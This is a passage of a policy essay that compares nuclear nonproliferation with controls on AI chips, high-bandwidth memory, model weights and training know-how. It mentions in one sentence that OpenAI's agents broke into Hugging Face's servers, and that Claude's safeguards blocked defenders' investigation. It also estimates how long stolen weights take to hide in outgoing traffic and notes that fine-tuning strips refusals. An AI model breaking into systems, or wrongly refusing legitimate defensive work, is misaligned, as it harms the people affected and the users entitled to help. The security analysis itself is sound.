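Recent prices seem to contradict this. By the end of October 2026, an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) in mainland China, about three times as much as a year earlier, although the H200 was by then two generations behind Nvidia's newest chips. The price would not have tripled if the H200 were quickly becoming useless. The likely explanation is that demand for AI computing has grown faster than China's supply, so older chips are still worth buying even though newer ones outperform them.

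For some purposes an ageing chip is all that anyone needs. Suppose that 750 eight-chip servers hold 6,000 H100s, each of which manages 4×10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, about 40% of its top speed. GPT-4 took about 2×10²⁵ operations to train, so these servers could repeat the calculation in

2×10²⁵ / (6,000 × 4×10¹⁴) ≈ 8.3 million seconds,

or a little over three months. Training methods also improve, so each year the same servers can produce a better model. An old stock of chips is therefore a poor basis for competing with the leading American companies, but it could still produce a model with some particular dangerous ability. Crude centrifuges pose the same problem.

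### Whether chips are excludable at all

AI Frontiers rejects the comparison because AI has no equivalent to plutonium or enriched uranium, the scarce materials a nuclear weapon needs. Computing power comes closest, but tight controls have not stopped large-scale smuggling, and the dominance of a few firms in Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and the United States is temporary. Chinese companies have strong economic reasons to catch up, and the know-how for slightly less advanced chips is already spreading. Better algorithms can also reduce the number of chips a developer needs.

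The objection overstates how excludable nuclear technology is. Enrichment plants, rather than uranium, are scarce, and determined states have stolen or developed the technology to build them. If a technology is excludable only when no determined state can get it, then enrichment technology isn't excludable either.

Prices are a better guide to how far chips are excludable. If the controls had no effect, an H200 server would cost about the same in China as elsewhere. The servers in the $170 million case averaged $227,000, and the recent Chinese price is about four times that. The comparison is rough, because the dates and models may differ and Beijing's import limits also push up the price. But it suggests the controls work somewhat like a heavy tax, which a rich buyer can pay on some of the chips it wants but probably not all. In November 2026 Martin Lau, president of the Chinese technology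 company Tencent, said the latest American rule "sets everyone back in China".

The claim that concentration is temporary is correct, but AI Frontiers itself accepts that export controls give the country that imposes them time before competitors catch up. That time is a benefit if someone uses it. Sastry and colleagues suggest using the most powerful computers, while they are still easy to govern, to build defences against AI systems that will eventually run on hardware that is harder to govern. Nuclear suppliers delayed competent states by only a few years, and the delay was useful mainly because it gave diplomats and intelligence agencies time to act.

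Refusing to sell may, however, shorten the window by encouraging the buyer to develop a substitute. Nvidia says that three years of overly broad controls strengthened its foreign competitors. The H200 episode is some evidence that sales would not reliably prevent this, because when Washington offered the chips, Beijing limited purchases to protect Huawei's market. China had made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal by 2015, seven years before the first controls. The controls have probably made Chinese companies more willing to buy from Huawei, but lifting them would not make the government abandon that goal.

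AI Frontiers' argument about models slightly behind the frontier is harder to answer. If freely available models are good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes, states have less need for large stocks of restricted chips, and waiting several years for them sets those states back much less. Withholding chips would then matter mainly for abilities that only the newest and largest models have, and only until someone publishes a model with the same abilities.

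## High-bandwidth memory

In December 2024 the United States restricted sales to China of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that supplies data to an AI chip's processor. By late 2026 Chinese chipmakers had a worse shortage of HBM than of processors. Few companies other than chipmakers need to buy bare stacks, so withholding them does little harm to ordinary trade. But a stack is about the size of a fingernail, and Chinese buyers stockpiled millions of them before the restrictions took effect.

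### Why the processor waits

A model's weights are stored in memory, and the processor has to fetch them before it can calculate with them. A language model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the processor has to fetch the weights again for each token. If the weights arrive slowly, the processor sits idle while it waits for them.

HBM is fast mainly because its connection to the processor is wide. A module of DDR5, the ordinary memory in servers, moves 64 bits at a time. According to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026), the fastest DDR5 from CXMT, China's largest memory maker, does this 8 billion times a second. That comes to 64 gigabytes (GB) a second. A stack of HBM3E, the generation that accounts for most HBM revenue, moves 1,024 bits at a time, up to 9.6 billion times a second. That is about 1,229 GB a second, or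 19 times as much.

Nvidia's B300 chip has eight stacks and reads from them at 8,000 GB a second in total. Eight of the DDR5 modules would manage 512 GB a second. For a model with 100 GB of weights, reading all of them once takes

100 / 8,000 = 0.0125 seconds with HBM, and

100 / 512 ≈ 0.2 seconds with ordinary memory.

A single user would get at most 80 tokens a second with HBM and about 5 with DDR5.

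The arithmetic takes far less time than reading the weights. At four bits per weight, 100 GB holds 200 billion weights, and each token needs about two operations per weight. The B300 can do up to 1.35×10¹⁶ such operations a second, so it finishes in 0.03 milliseconds and is then idle until more data arrives. Operators use this idle time by producing one token for each of many users every time the chip reads the weights. About 420 users would keep the B300 busy. With ordinary memory it would take about 6,600 users, and each would wait 16 times as long for every token. These figures ignore the data a model stores about each conversation, which also takes up memory.

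Processing a user's request before answering it puts less strain on memory, because the model can handle all the request's tokens together, so a chip with slower memory is still useful for that stage.

### Stacking the dies

HBM starts as DRAM, the kind of memory used in ordinary computers. The maker etches holes through each die (a single piece of silicon) and fills them with copper to form vertical wires, called through-silicon vias. It also glues the silicon to a carrier to keep it from breaking and grinds it down to about 50 micrometres.

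According to the American manufacturer Micron, dies that pass a test then go on top of a logic die, which connects the memory to the rest of the system, and a thicker memory die completes and strengthens the stack. HBM3E stacks have 8 or 12 memory dies. SK Hynix, the market leader, joins the dies by a method that CXMT has also chosen, according to ZDNet Korea's *中 D램 업체, HBM3 개발 난항…韓 추격 아직 '시기 상조'*. In this method, a machine tacks each die in place with heat, heats the whole stack to finish the joints, and then applies a liquid resin that hardens around them.

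One bad die or joint can ruin a stack. If each of eight layers comes out right 96% of the time, 72% of the stacks work. At 84% per layer, only 25% do. Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* gave similar figures in the autumn of 2026, citing sources who said that about 70% of SK Hynix's HBM3E was usable, but only 20% to 30% of CXMT's. The causes of CXMT's losses aren't public, but moderate improvements at each step could together raise its yield a lot.

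HBM does not need the newest lithography, but CXMT's experience suggests that assembling a stack is at least as hard as making the most advanced DRAM. CXMT has become the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker, with about 10% of global revenue, but still struggles to turn its DRAM into working stacks. In August 2024, Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT begins mass-producing HBM2 memory well ahead of schedule* had described assembly as the less challenging of the two.

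### Three makers and two governments

SK Hynix had 50% of the world's HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to rounded figures cited by Reuters. SK Hynix and Samsung are South Korean, so the US government depends more on another government to control HBM than to control Nvidia's chips. American rules cover HBM made abroad with American technology, but South Korea is better placed to watch what its own companies ship.

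Samsung had failed to win much business from Western AI chip designers, and it sold to Chinese customers instead. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) counts 11.4 million stacks that Samsung supplied directly to China. Other suppliers brought China's stockpile to 13 million, enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. Samsung supplied 7 million stacks, more than half of that stockpile, in a single month, because the United States announced its controls on 2 December 2024 but did not require sellers to comply until 31 December.

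Refusing Chinese customers costs the makers less now, because HBM is scarce everywhere. SK Hynix told investors in late 2026 that demand was "overwhelming supply". In a glut, the makers would again be tempted to sell to China. Samsung and SK Hynix also run some of their biggest memory plants in China, so Beijing can put pressure on both.

### What counts as HBM

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) sets the American definition. It divides a stack's bandwidth in GB per second by its area in square millimetres, and requires a licence for China and other restricted destinations if the result is more than 2. Every HBM stack in production at the time exceeded that limit. Dividing by area stops buyers from getting round the rule with more, smaller stacks. Relabelling the product doesn't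 help either, because the definition doesn't depend on industry standards.

The rule applies only to memory sold separately. Once a company has packaged the stacks with a processor, the rules for chips apply instead, and the company can export the package to China, memory included, if the processor is weak enough. Patel and colleagues allege that two companies, CoAsia Electronics and Faraday, supplied China with HBM attached to chips that did not work. A buyer could remove the stacks and use them. The companies' revenue returned to normal after Patel and colleagues exposed the trade, so they believe it stopped. Epoch AI still uses unusual revenue at both firms to estimate smuggling, but calls the result highly speculative.

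One exception to the rule resembles the accounting used for nuclear material. A company based in the United States or certain allied countries may send older, slower stacks to a packaging plant in China without a licence. If the plant belongs to a company from outside those countries, it must send the finished chips back to the exporter, which counts the stacks inside them. If the count is off by more than 1%, the exporter must stop further shipments until it resolves the discrepancy, and must report it to the American government if it can't do so within 60 days.

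A 1% tolerance would be far too loose for a large enrichment plant, but it is more reasonable for memory. If a plant lost 10,000 of a million stacks, those stacks would be enough for about 1,250 AI chips at eight stacks each, too few to matter much to a country that wants millions of chips.

### CXMT's slow start

Early reports of Chinese HBM were too optimistic. The August 2024 article repeated a claim, about two years premature, that CXMT was already mass-producing HBM2, an old generation. In November 2026 Tom's Hardware still found no Chinese company that could make HBM in volume. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) describes Chinese memory makers as rapidly narrowing the gap and cites their plans to ship HBM3 by 2026. But in April of that year CXMT, which had aimed to begin mass-producing HBM3 in the first half, was still ordering only enough materials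 for samples.

CXMT has since moved to HBM3E. It has sent samples to several Chinese chip designers and planned limited production before the end of 2026. In tests, its HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3. People familiar with the company put it three to five years behind the leaders, according to Asianet Newsable's *China's CXMT starts HBM3E production amid US semiconductor curbs*. SK Hynix and Samsung began selling HBM3E in 2024 and have since moved to HBM4.

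Money is unlikely to hold CXMT back, since it made a profit of $19.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026. It has also hired engineers from all three leading makers. Equipment is a more serious constraint, but the controls on it have gaps. American rules restrict tools that etch the deep holes for the vias, but according to Epoch AI, the Japanese firm Tokyo Electron can still sell such tools to China, and most bonding equipment is uncontrolled. CXMT also bought years' worth of tools in 2024. If its planned 2027 expansion goes reasonably well, China could have HBM3E in useful quantities by about 2028, long before it is likely to have a commercial EUV machine.

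### How far memory limits Chinese chips

In trade talks in 2025, Chinese negotiators asked Washington to relax its controls on HBM. According to Patel and colleagues, the negotiators did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC. This is good evidence that memory was the tighter limit at the time, although their firm, SemiAnalysis, favours stricter controls. SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. It thought Huawei could have made more than 5 million of these chips with unlimited memory.

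Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Patel and colleagues give the same figure for 2025, which is four times what American officials had thought possible. Output in both years relies heavily on foreign parts.

| Huawei chip | Memory | Estimated output in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese and not HBM | 750,000 |
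| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled earlier | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Newly smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Epoch AI's figure for chips with Chinese HBM is close to the SemiAnalysis forecast, but half of the total comes from Huawei's 950PR, which apparently has no HBM. Huawei and Tom's Hardware both say the chip uses Huawei's own HBM, but Epoch AI points out that in a purported photograph the memory sits too far from the processor to be HBM. The 950PR reads memory at 1,600 GB a second, so it would take about 0.06 seconds to read 100 GB of weights, five times as long as the B300. Huawei sells it mainly for processing users' requests, where slow memory does less harm.

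The 1.5 million chips together have less than 4% of the computing power that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship in 2026. If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, its share would stay at around 1% through 2028. The shortage has also raised prices. Chinese buyers pay several times the normal price for HBM through unofficial channels, and Huawei and three other Chinese designers have raised their chip prices by 20% to 50%.

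### Counting stacks or watching factories

A stack is roughly 11 mm square and less than 1 mm thick. A thousand stacks, enough for 125 chips, would fit in a briefcase even in protective trays. The finished chips would fill about sixteen eight-chip servers, which would take up several racks. A loose stack also cannot report its location, as an AI chip can, because it doesn't operate until someone connects it to a processor.

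The factories are much easier to watch. Without inspecting anything, journalists and analysts have found that CXMT has three large DRAM plants, two in Hefei and one in Beijing, and is building an HBM packaging plant in Shanghai that will cost at least $2.5 billion. They have also found that XMC, a smaller company in Wuhan, has been building an HBM line since early 2024.

A plant's location doesn't show how much HBM it makes. CXMT uses about 9% of its DRAM wafers for HBM, a share that could exceed 30% by 2030, and the same buildings make memory for phones and laptops. Other Chinese firms can also stack the DRAM chips. Foreign toolmakers' sales to China give some indication of HBM output, but will become less informative as Chinese companies learn to make the tools themselves.

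### Other uses of HBM

HBM is far more specific to AI than lithography is. A ban on bare HBM stacks leaves a country free to make chips for cars, phones and washing machines, which need ordinary memory or none. However, supercomputers for weather forecasting and physics also use HBM, and the Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledges that some consumer electronics contain it.

Controls on HBM can't separate safe AI from dangerous AI, since the same stack could be used for a medical model or one that writes cyberweapons. They do meet the other half of this test well, because most countries never buy HBM separately. These countries buy finished AI chips with the memory already inside, much as they buy reactor fuel. Refusing to sell bare stacks mainly affects countries that want to build their own AI chips.

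### Memory or the finished chip

For that reason, memory is the better of the two to withhold if the aim is to stop a country from making its own AI chips. Restricting it disturbs less trade, and there are only three main sellers to watch. It is the worse choice if the aim is to keep AI computing out of a country altogether, because stacks are easier to smuggle and finished chips already contain memory. An Nvidia H200 contains six stacks of HBM3E. If the American rule of January 2026 had led to a million H200s reaching China, which was possible according to one estimate, they would have contained 6 million stacks, three times what SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to produce that year.

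Withholding memory will also matter less as CXMT expands. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei can get from Chinese makers, and that the ratio will fall to 11 by 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from about 3 times to 9 times, largely because Huawei can't use TSMC's newest manufacturing processes. By then, weak processors may hold China back almost as much as the shortage of memory does.

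## Frontier model weights

Lithography machines, chips and memory help to make or run a model, while weights are the finished model, stored as a file. Weights are therefore an obvious thing to withhold, and most leading American developers already keep their best ones private. But a file is much easier to copy than a machine, and other companies publish models that are only a few months behind the best private ones.

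### More than fuel, less than a plant

Model weights are the product of a training run, much as enriched uranium is the product of an enrichment plant. Nuclear suppliers withhold enrichment technology but freely sell uranium enriched to reactor grade. Private American AI developers withhold the weights as well as the means of making them, and sell only the outputs of hosted models.

One reason to be stricter is that weights also work somewhat like a plant. Unlike reactor fuel, which is used up within a few years, a model can produce answers for as long as someone runs it. The owner can also train it further, to add a skill or remove a refusal, at a small fraction of the original cost. But weights alone do not let their owner train a better model from scratch, which takes data, know-how and far more chips.

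The centrifuge designs that Khan took from Urenco were also easy to copy, but Pakistan still had to build the machines. Someone who copies a model needs only a suitable computer to run it. A model with a trillion parameters (another word for weights), each stored in one byte, takes up 1,000 gigabytes (GB). A standard server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, each with 141 GB of memory, has 1,128 GB in total and can just hold the model. Such a server cost about $900,000 in October 2026, even at mainland China's inflated prices.

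Serving millions of customers would take thousands of these servers. Chip controls therefore still limit how widely a country could use a stolen model, but they would hardly hinder a small group that needs only one copy.

### Thirteen minutes to copy

For a model with N parameters of b bytes each, sent over a line that carries R bits a second, copying takes

8 × N × b / R seconds,

because a byte has eight bits. For a trillion parameters at one byte each, over a 10-gigabit line of the kind common in data centres, that is

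8 × 10¹² / 10¹⁰ = 800 seconds,

or a little over 13 minutes. Storing each weight in half a byte, as many operators do, halves the time. A home connection that uploads 100 megabits a second would need about 22 hours.

Copying a model's weights leaves the original file intact. Material accountancy detects missing material, so it would not reveal the copying, even if an inspector checked the file every day.

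The inspector could look for traces of the copying instead, since computers keep logs of who opened a file and how much data left the building. But a skilled attacker can alter logs, and developers constantly copy their own models. A company that served this model on 100,000 H200s would hold 12,500 copies, one per server, and would load another whenever a server restarted. Searching a suspect's computers might not help either, because an encrypted copy looks like random data. An outsider can therefore often see that a country has the data centres to train a frontier model, but not whether it holds a stolen one.

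The file's size does make it slower to steal. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in May 2025 that it had begun limiting how fast data could leave the systems that hold its weights. At one megabit a second, a one-terabyte file would take 93 days to transfer.

A busy service can't set the limit that low because it has to send answers to customers. Suppose each server produces 10,000 tokens a second at about four bytes each, or 0.32 megabits a second. A thousand servers then send 320 megabits a second of legitimate traffic. A thief who managed to hide the weights in 1% of it would need

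8 × 10¹² / (0.01 × 3.2 × 10⁸) = 2.5 million seconds,

or 29 days. That is long enough for a watchful company to notice something, but the time shrinks as the service grows.

### An export control on weights

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department tried to control weights by a general rule, which the law firm Jenner & Block calls "first-of-its-kind" in *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. The restriction was part of the Diffusion Rule, better known for sorting countries into groups for chip sales. It added model weights to the list of goods and technology that need an export licence, under Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091.

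Entry 4E091 covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, about five times as many as GPT-4. It exempted every open-weight model and any closed model weaker than the best open-weight one. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) justifies the control in its preamble, saying that advanced models might help non-experts make biological or chemical weapons and might aid offensive cyber operations.

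The rule also covered models made abroad. According to the text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), if a foreign data centre containing controlled chips based on American technology produced a model above the threshold, the model's weights were subject to American law wherever they went. Fine-tuning or compressing the model did not exempt it. A cloud company that rented out computers for such a training run was supposed to ask customers based outside the United States and its closest allies whether they planned to export the resulting model. If the company didn't ask, it risked being treated as an accomplice.

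Companies headquartered in the allied group could receive weights without a licence, even at sites elsewhere, provided the site was not in China or another arms-embargoed country. They had to store the weights in a facility that met three paragraphs of the department's security guidelines for data centres. Nuclear suppliers similarly require buyers to protect nuclear material, but weights, unlike that material, can be stolen without physically removing anything.

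A developer needed a licence to send a powerful closed model to an Indian company, for example, but the exemptions left it free to publish the same weights to everyone. The government had no wish to ban open models, and a licence can't do much about a file that anyone can download. With these exemptions, the rule restricted only developers that already had good commercial reasons to keep their weights secret. Its main practical effect would have been on where they stored copies abroad.

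The second exemption would also have ended the control on each closed model once a stronger open-weight model appeared. If open models trail closed ones by four months, each control would have lasted about four months.

### What became of the rule

No exporter ever had to comply with the rule. Most of it was due to apply from 15 May 2025, and the security paragraphs from January 2026. On 13 May 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) announced that the government was dropping the rule, saying it would have stifled American innovation.

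A press release can't repeal a regulation, however, so the text remained in the regulations. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the situation in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision of 12 May. Commerce argued that it had only begun rescinding the rule and was telling the public how it meant to use its discretion. GAO accepted the first point but rejected the second, because Commerce had told its enforcement staff to ignore the rule entirely and no further step was pending on that instruction.

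GAO concluded that the blanket refusal to enforce was a rule, which the Congressional Review Act required Commerce to submit to Congress before it took effect. The decision established that the export control on weights was still legally in force a year after the announcement, but it did not revive enforcement.

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered even Anthropic's non-citizen employees. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

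The order rested on two other legal grounds, a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology and a provision about foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that Commerce was treating the model itself as the controlled item, whereas the 2025 rule covered its weights. Commerce was also treating a customer's use of a hosted model as an export, contrary to its own published advice on cloud software.

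The legal case is stronger for weights than for hosted access. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a customer who sends a question and gets an answer has probably not received the technology, but that someone with access to the weights probably has. The order therefore had its strongest legal basis when applied to the foreign employees who handled the weights. The essay adds that Commerce had no classification to use for weights because it had rescinded the rule in May 2025. On GAO's reading, entry 4E091 still existed, but Commerce would have had to start enforcing a rule it had called "ill-conceived and counterproductive".

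On 26 June Commerce exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of approved organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5 (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Four days later it withdrew the requirement for both models (Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). The head of the Bureau of Industry and Security later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). One department could impose the restriction in a day and lift it in 18 days, which is much faster than nuclear suppliers can act and much less predictable for anyone who depends on the supply.

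The 2025 rule formally ended on 19 November 2026. Its replacement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), confirms that nobody had enforced it. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists entry 4E091 and the rule on foreign-made weights among the deletions. The new controls it describes all concern chips, chipmaking and data centres.

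The replacement does make it harder for Chinese companies to produce powerful weights abroad. Its licence requirement for data centres that rent computing to them applies above 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. At 4×10¹⁴ operations a second each, they would need

10²⁶ / (760 × 4×10¹⁴) ≈ 3.3×10⁸ seconds,

or more than ten years, to reach the threshold of the old weights control. A company could shorten this by renting from several unconnected data centres, though it would then have to divide the training among them.

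In early December 2026, the United States had no export rule in force specifically for model weights. Mayer Brown points out that the Commerce Department could still create one through a category it keeps for newly controlled technology.

### Five companies, or everyone

NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, SpaceXAI and Meta as the major American frontier laboratories. If these five were the only holders of frontier model weights, the United States would be in an excellent position to withhold them. Enrichment technology had more owners, in more countries, when the nuclear suppliers began to coordinate.

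The number depends on how close to the frontier a model has to be. The same article cites a count by the newspaper Nikkei that found ten leading Chinese AI companies released 16 models in September 2026. Many Chinese developers publish their weights. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Moonshot, one of these developers, says its Kimi K3 trails the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI overall but beats Claude Fable 5 at rebuilding software projects from scratch. Anyone with enough hardware can hold a copy of Kimi K3, including governments that could not have trained it.

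For such a government, the lead time is how long it takes somebody to publish an equivalent model. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were four months behind the best closed ones. In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found a gap of four to seven months on cyber tasks. By comparison, China may need about five years to match an American chip and, counting from its first serious effort, well over a decade to match an EUV machine.

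The real gap may be larger than tests show, because developers know which tests matter and can train for them, and a model that matches another on short tasks may still be worse at long or unfamiliar ones. The British range is more useful here than a general average because it concerns an ability that worries governments. Even a true gap of a year would be short by nuclear standards.

The gap also depends partly on whether developers choose to publish. A country has to solve the engineering to copy an EUV machine, but it can get an open model as long as one capable developer keeps publishing. If every capable developer agreed to stop, most countries would have to obtain thousands of chips and learn to train a model, which would take years. A published model is available everywhere on the same day, whereas Pakistan's centrifuge technology took many years to spread to three countries.

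Stopping theft of the weights might not widen the gap much. American agencies said in September 2026 that six companies based in China had used the answers of American models to train their own (eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026)). This method, called distillation, requires access to a hosted model but not to its weights.

### Publishing cannot be undone

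Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in an evening because the weights were on computers it controlled. Moonshot can't do the same with Kimi K3 because people have already downloaded the weights. It could change the licence, but that would stop only users who chose to comply. It could also take the file off its website, but existing copies would still work, and people could share them.

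The developer of an open-weight model also cannot see how people use it on their own computers. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. Because the company could see this use, it was able to ban the accounts.

Safeguards also do not last well once a model's weights are released. Some are separate programs that check questions and answers, and a user who downloads the weights can leave those out. Others come from training the model to refuse, and further training can remove them. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that once the weights are open such safeguards are "effectively meaningless". The same would be true of stolen weights. According to Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic says Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted. A thief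 who took Fable 5's weights could therefore expect to get something close to Mythos 5, the restricted model.

Lending weights to selected users carries a similar risk. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for access, and within about a week someone had posted the files publicly. A year later the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a model. Neither was among the very best models at the time. Weights can't be supplied on black-box terms like Urenco's, because a customer who receives the file has everything needed to pass it on.

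### Guarding the file

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, provides the standard way of describing weight security. It identifies 38 ways to attack a laboratory, from bribing staff to exploiting unknown software flaws, and defines five security levels by the attacker each should withstand.

| Level | Attacker the laboratory should be able to stop | Attacker's rough budget |
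|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Up to $1 billion |

RAND recommended keeping fewer copies of the weights on fewer systems and giving fewer people access to them. This advice is hard to follow for a popular hosted service, which needs thousands of working copies. A developer can encrypt the weights except while a chip is using them, but it then has to trust the chip. RAND thought that defending against the most capable states would take years of further investment.

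Laboratories have since tightened their security, though most of the public evidence comes from their own statements. When Anthropic introduced its limits on outgoing data in 2025, it said it had more than 100 security controls, including a requirement that a second person approve certain kinds of access. Its published standard did not aim to stop a state programme that targeted the company specifically. That is roughly level 3 on RAND's scale, which would be inadequate for a component meant to be withheld from states.

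A recent case at OpenAI suggests that insiders are a serious problem. In October 2026 the Justice Department charged one of the company's engineers, Abdulrahman Alfozan, with hiding a recorder in an executive conference room. A court filing says he had also used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia, and that he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI company. Nobody has publicly accused him of taking weights, and no court has yet tested the charge.

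Some OpenAI staff had been warning about security since before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, they thought foreign governments could obtain sensitive information fairly easily, partly because anyone with access to the company's code could see the technical details of many projects. In August 2026 an executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work. OpenAI says it invests heavily in protection and that its recent actions show the programme working, but moving that many engineers at once suggests that the earlier arrangements were inadequate.

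Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic until September 2026, went further, telling a podcast he was 90% sure that Chinese spies were already inside both companies and could take a model whenever they liked. NDTV's account of the interview includes no evidence for this, and a researcher would not normally know who the spies were. He complains more specifically that the laboratories vet staff far less strictly than defence contractors do, and he wants mandatory background checks. Khan's theft from Urenco supports his case for stricter vetting.

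Stricter vetting would have a drawback. The June order against Anthropic briefly barred the company's own foreign staff from its new models, and exempting them was among Commerce's first changes. Will DePue, who left OpenAI in April 2026, argues that competition is too close for AI leaders to give up speed for security. If he is right, the companies won't reach RAND's highest security levels unless a government requires it or their rivals accept the same delay.

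### What a few months are worth

The short lead matters more if people can build a defence quickly. A model that finds unknown flaws in software can help the software's owners repair them. If defenders have it four to seven months before attackers do, they can fix many of the worst flaws first. In June 2026 the American government let organisations that run and protect critical infrastructure regain access to Mythos 5 first, which makes sense only if an early start is valuable. But hospitals and utilities often take longer than seven months to update their machines.

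Biological weapons are a harder case because new vaccines, stockpiles and checks on orders for synthetic DNA can take years to put in place. A delay of a few months would mostly postpone the danger, so withholding one developer's weights would be useful mainly as part of an agreement that also covered the developers who publish theirs.

Supporters of open weights argue that withholding them harms defenders too. In a July 2026 letter, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open models, and said that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. For example, when OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face's investigators turned to open-weight models after Claude's safeguards mistook their work for an attack. This is a good reason to give defenders suitable access early,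 but a weaker reason to give attackers the weights on the same day. However, any list of approved defenders will leave out some who need help, especially small organisations and foreign ones.

Theft would not necessarily end the benefit of withholding. A state that stole a frontier model would have a strong reason to keep it secret, to preserve its advantage and to hide how it got in. One more state would then have the model, but criminal groups and most other governments would still have to wait. However, the thief might sell the model, as Khan's network sold stolen centrifuge technology, and a copied model would be far easier to sell than a centrifuge.

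## Training know-how

Weights let their owner run a model, but building the next one takes know-how. Developers have published some of it, such as the transformer, the neural-network design behind most of today's language models, which Google researchers described in 2017. Other parts are secret recipes that specify what data to use and in what proportions, how to reward the model during training, and the many settings that keep a long run stable. The rest is tacit skill, the judgment of people who have trained large models and can tell, for example, whether an odd reading during a run is harmless.

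A government cannot withhold ideas that have already been published. It can try to guard training recipes, but they fit on a memory stick. Tacit skill may be the easiest part to keep in the country, because it spreads mainly when the people who have it move.

### What bomb designers could not write down

The best-known argument that a dangerous technology depends on such skill concerns nuclear weapons. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue that designing a bomb takes knowledge that exists in people, not in equations or diagrams. If the designers stopped work and trained no successors, their knowledge would die with them, and a later generation would have to reinvent the bomb. In their newspaper summary, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they compare this knowledge to riding a bicycle, which nobody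 learns from a list of instructions.

Much of their evidence comes from interviews with American designers, which MacKenzie (1996) reprints with the article in *Knowing Machines*. The designers used computer programs of up to a million lines, but even these left out important physics. They considered a prediction "pretty good" if the actual explosion came within 25% of it. Knowing which approximations to trust took experience. One designer tried to put all this knowledge into a classified textbook and couldn't. A newcomer needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully, and in the late 1980s the United States had only about fifty good designers.

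In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed diagram and description of the American plutonium bomb. The Soviet team set out to copy the design but still needed four years, slightly longer than the original project. The team's leader, Yuli Khariton, first asked for 70 people but eventually needed many times that number. He later said that his team had to repeat all the same calculations and experiments.

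This evidence is weaker than it looks. The Soviet Union also had to build a plutonium industry during those four years, so the time taken doesn't measure the difficulty of design alone. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that the American designers had a reason to stress their own judgment, because they were resisting a ban on nuclear tests. Other countries' first tests all seem to have worked, although most of these countries had little contact with earlier programmes. MacKenzie and Spinardi also accept that someone willing to take short cuts might assemble a crude bomb fairly quickly. Tacit skill seems to matter most for advanced weapons, much as it does for commercial centrifuges.

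### Code, logs and large runs

A training run leaves far better records than a nuclear test, which quickly destroys the nearest instruments. The developer keeps the code, the settings, a log of every step and saved copies of the weights. Developers can also test ideas cheaply on small models, whereas bomb designers had few tests and each was expensive. Training also involves no manual work comparable to machining plutonium. These differences suggest that tacit skill makes up a smaller share of the know-how in AI than in weapons design.

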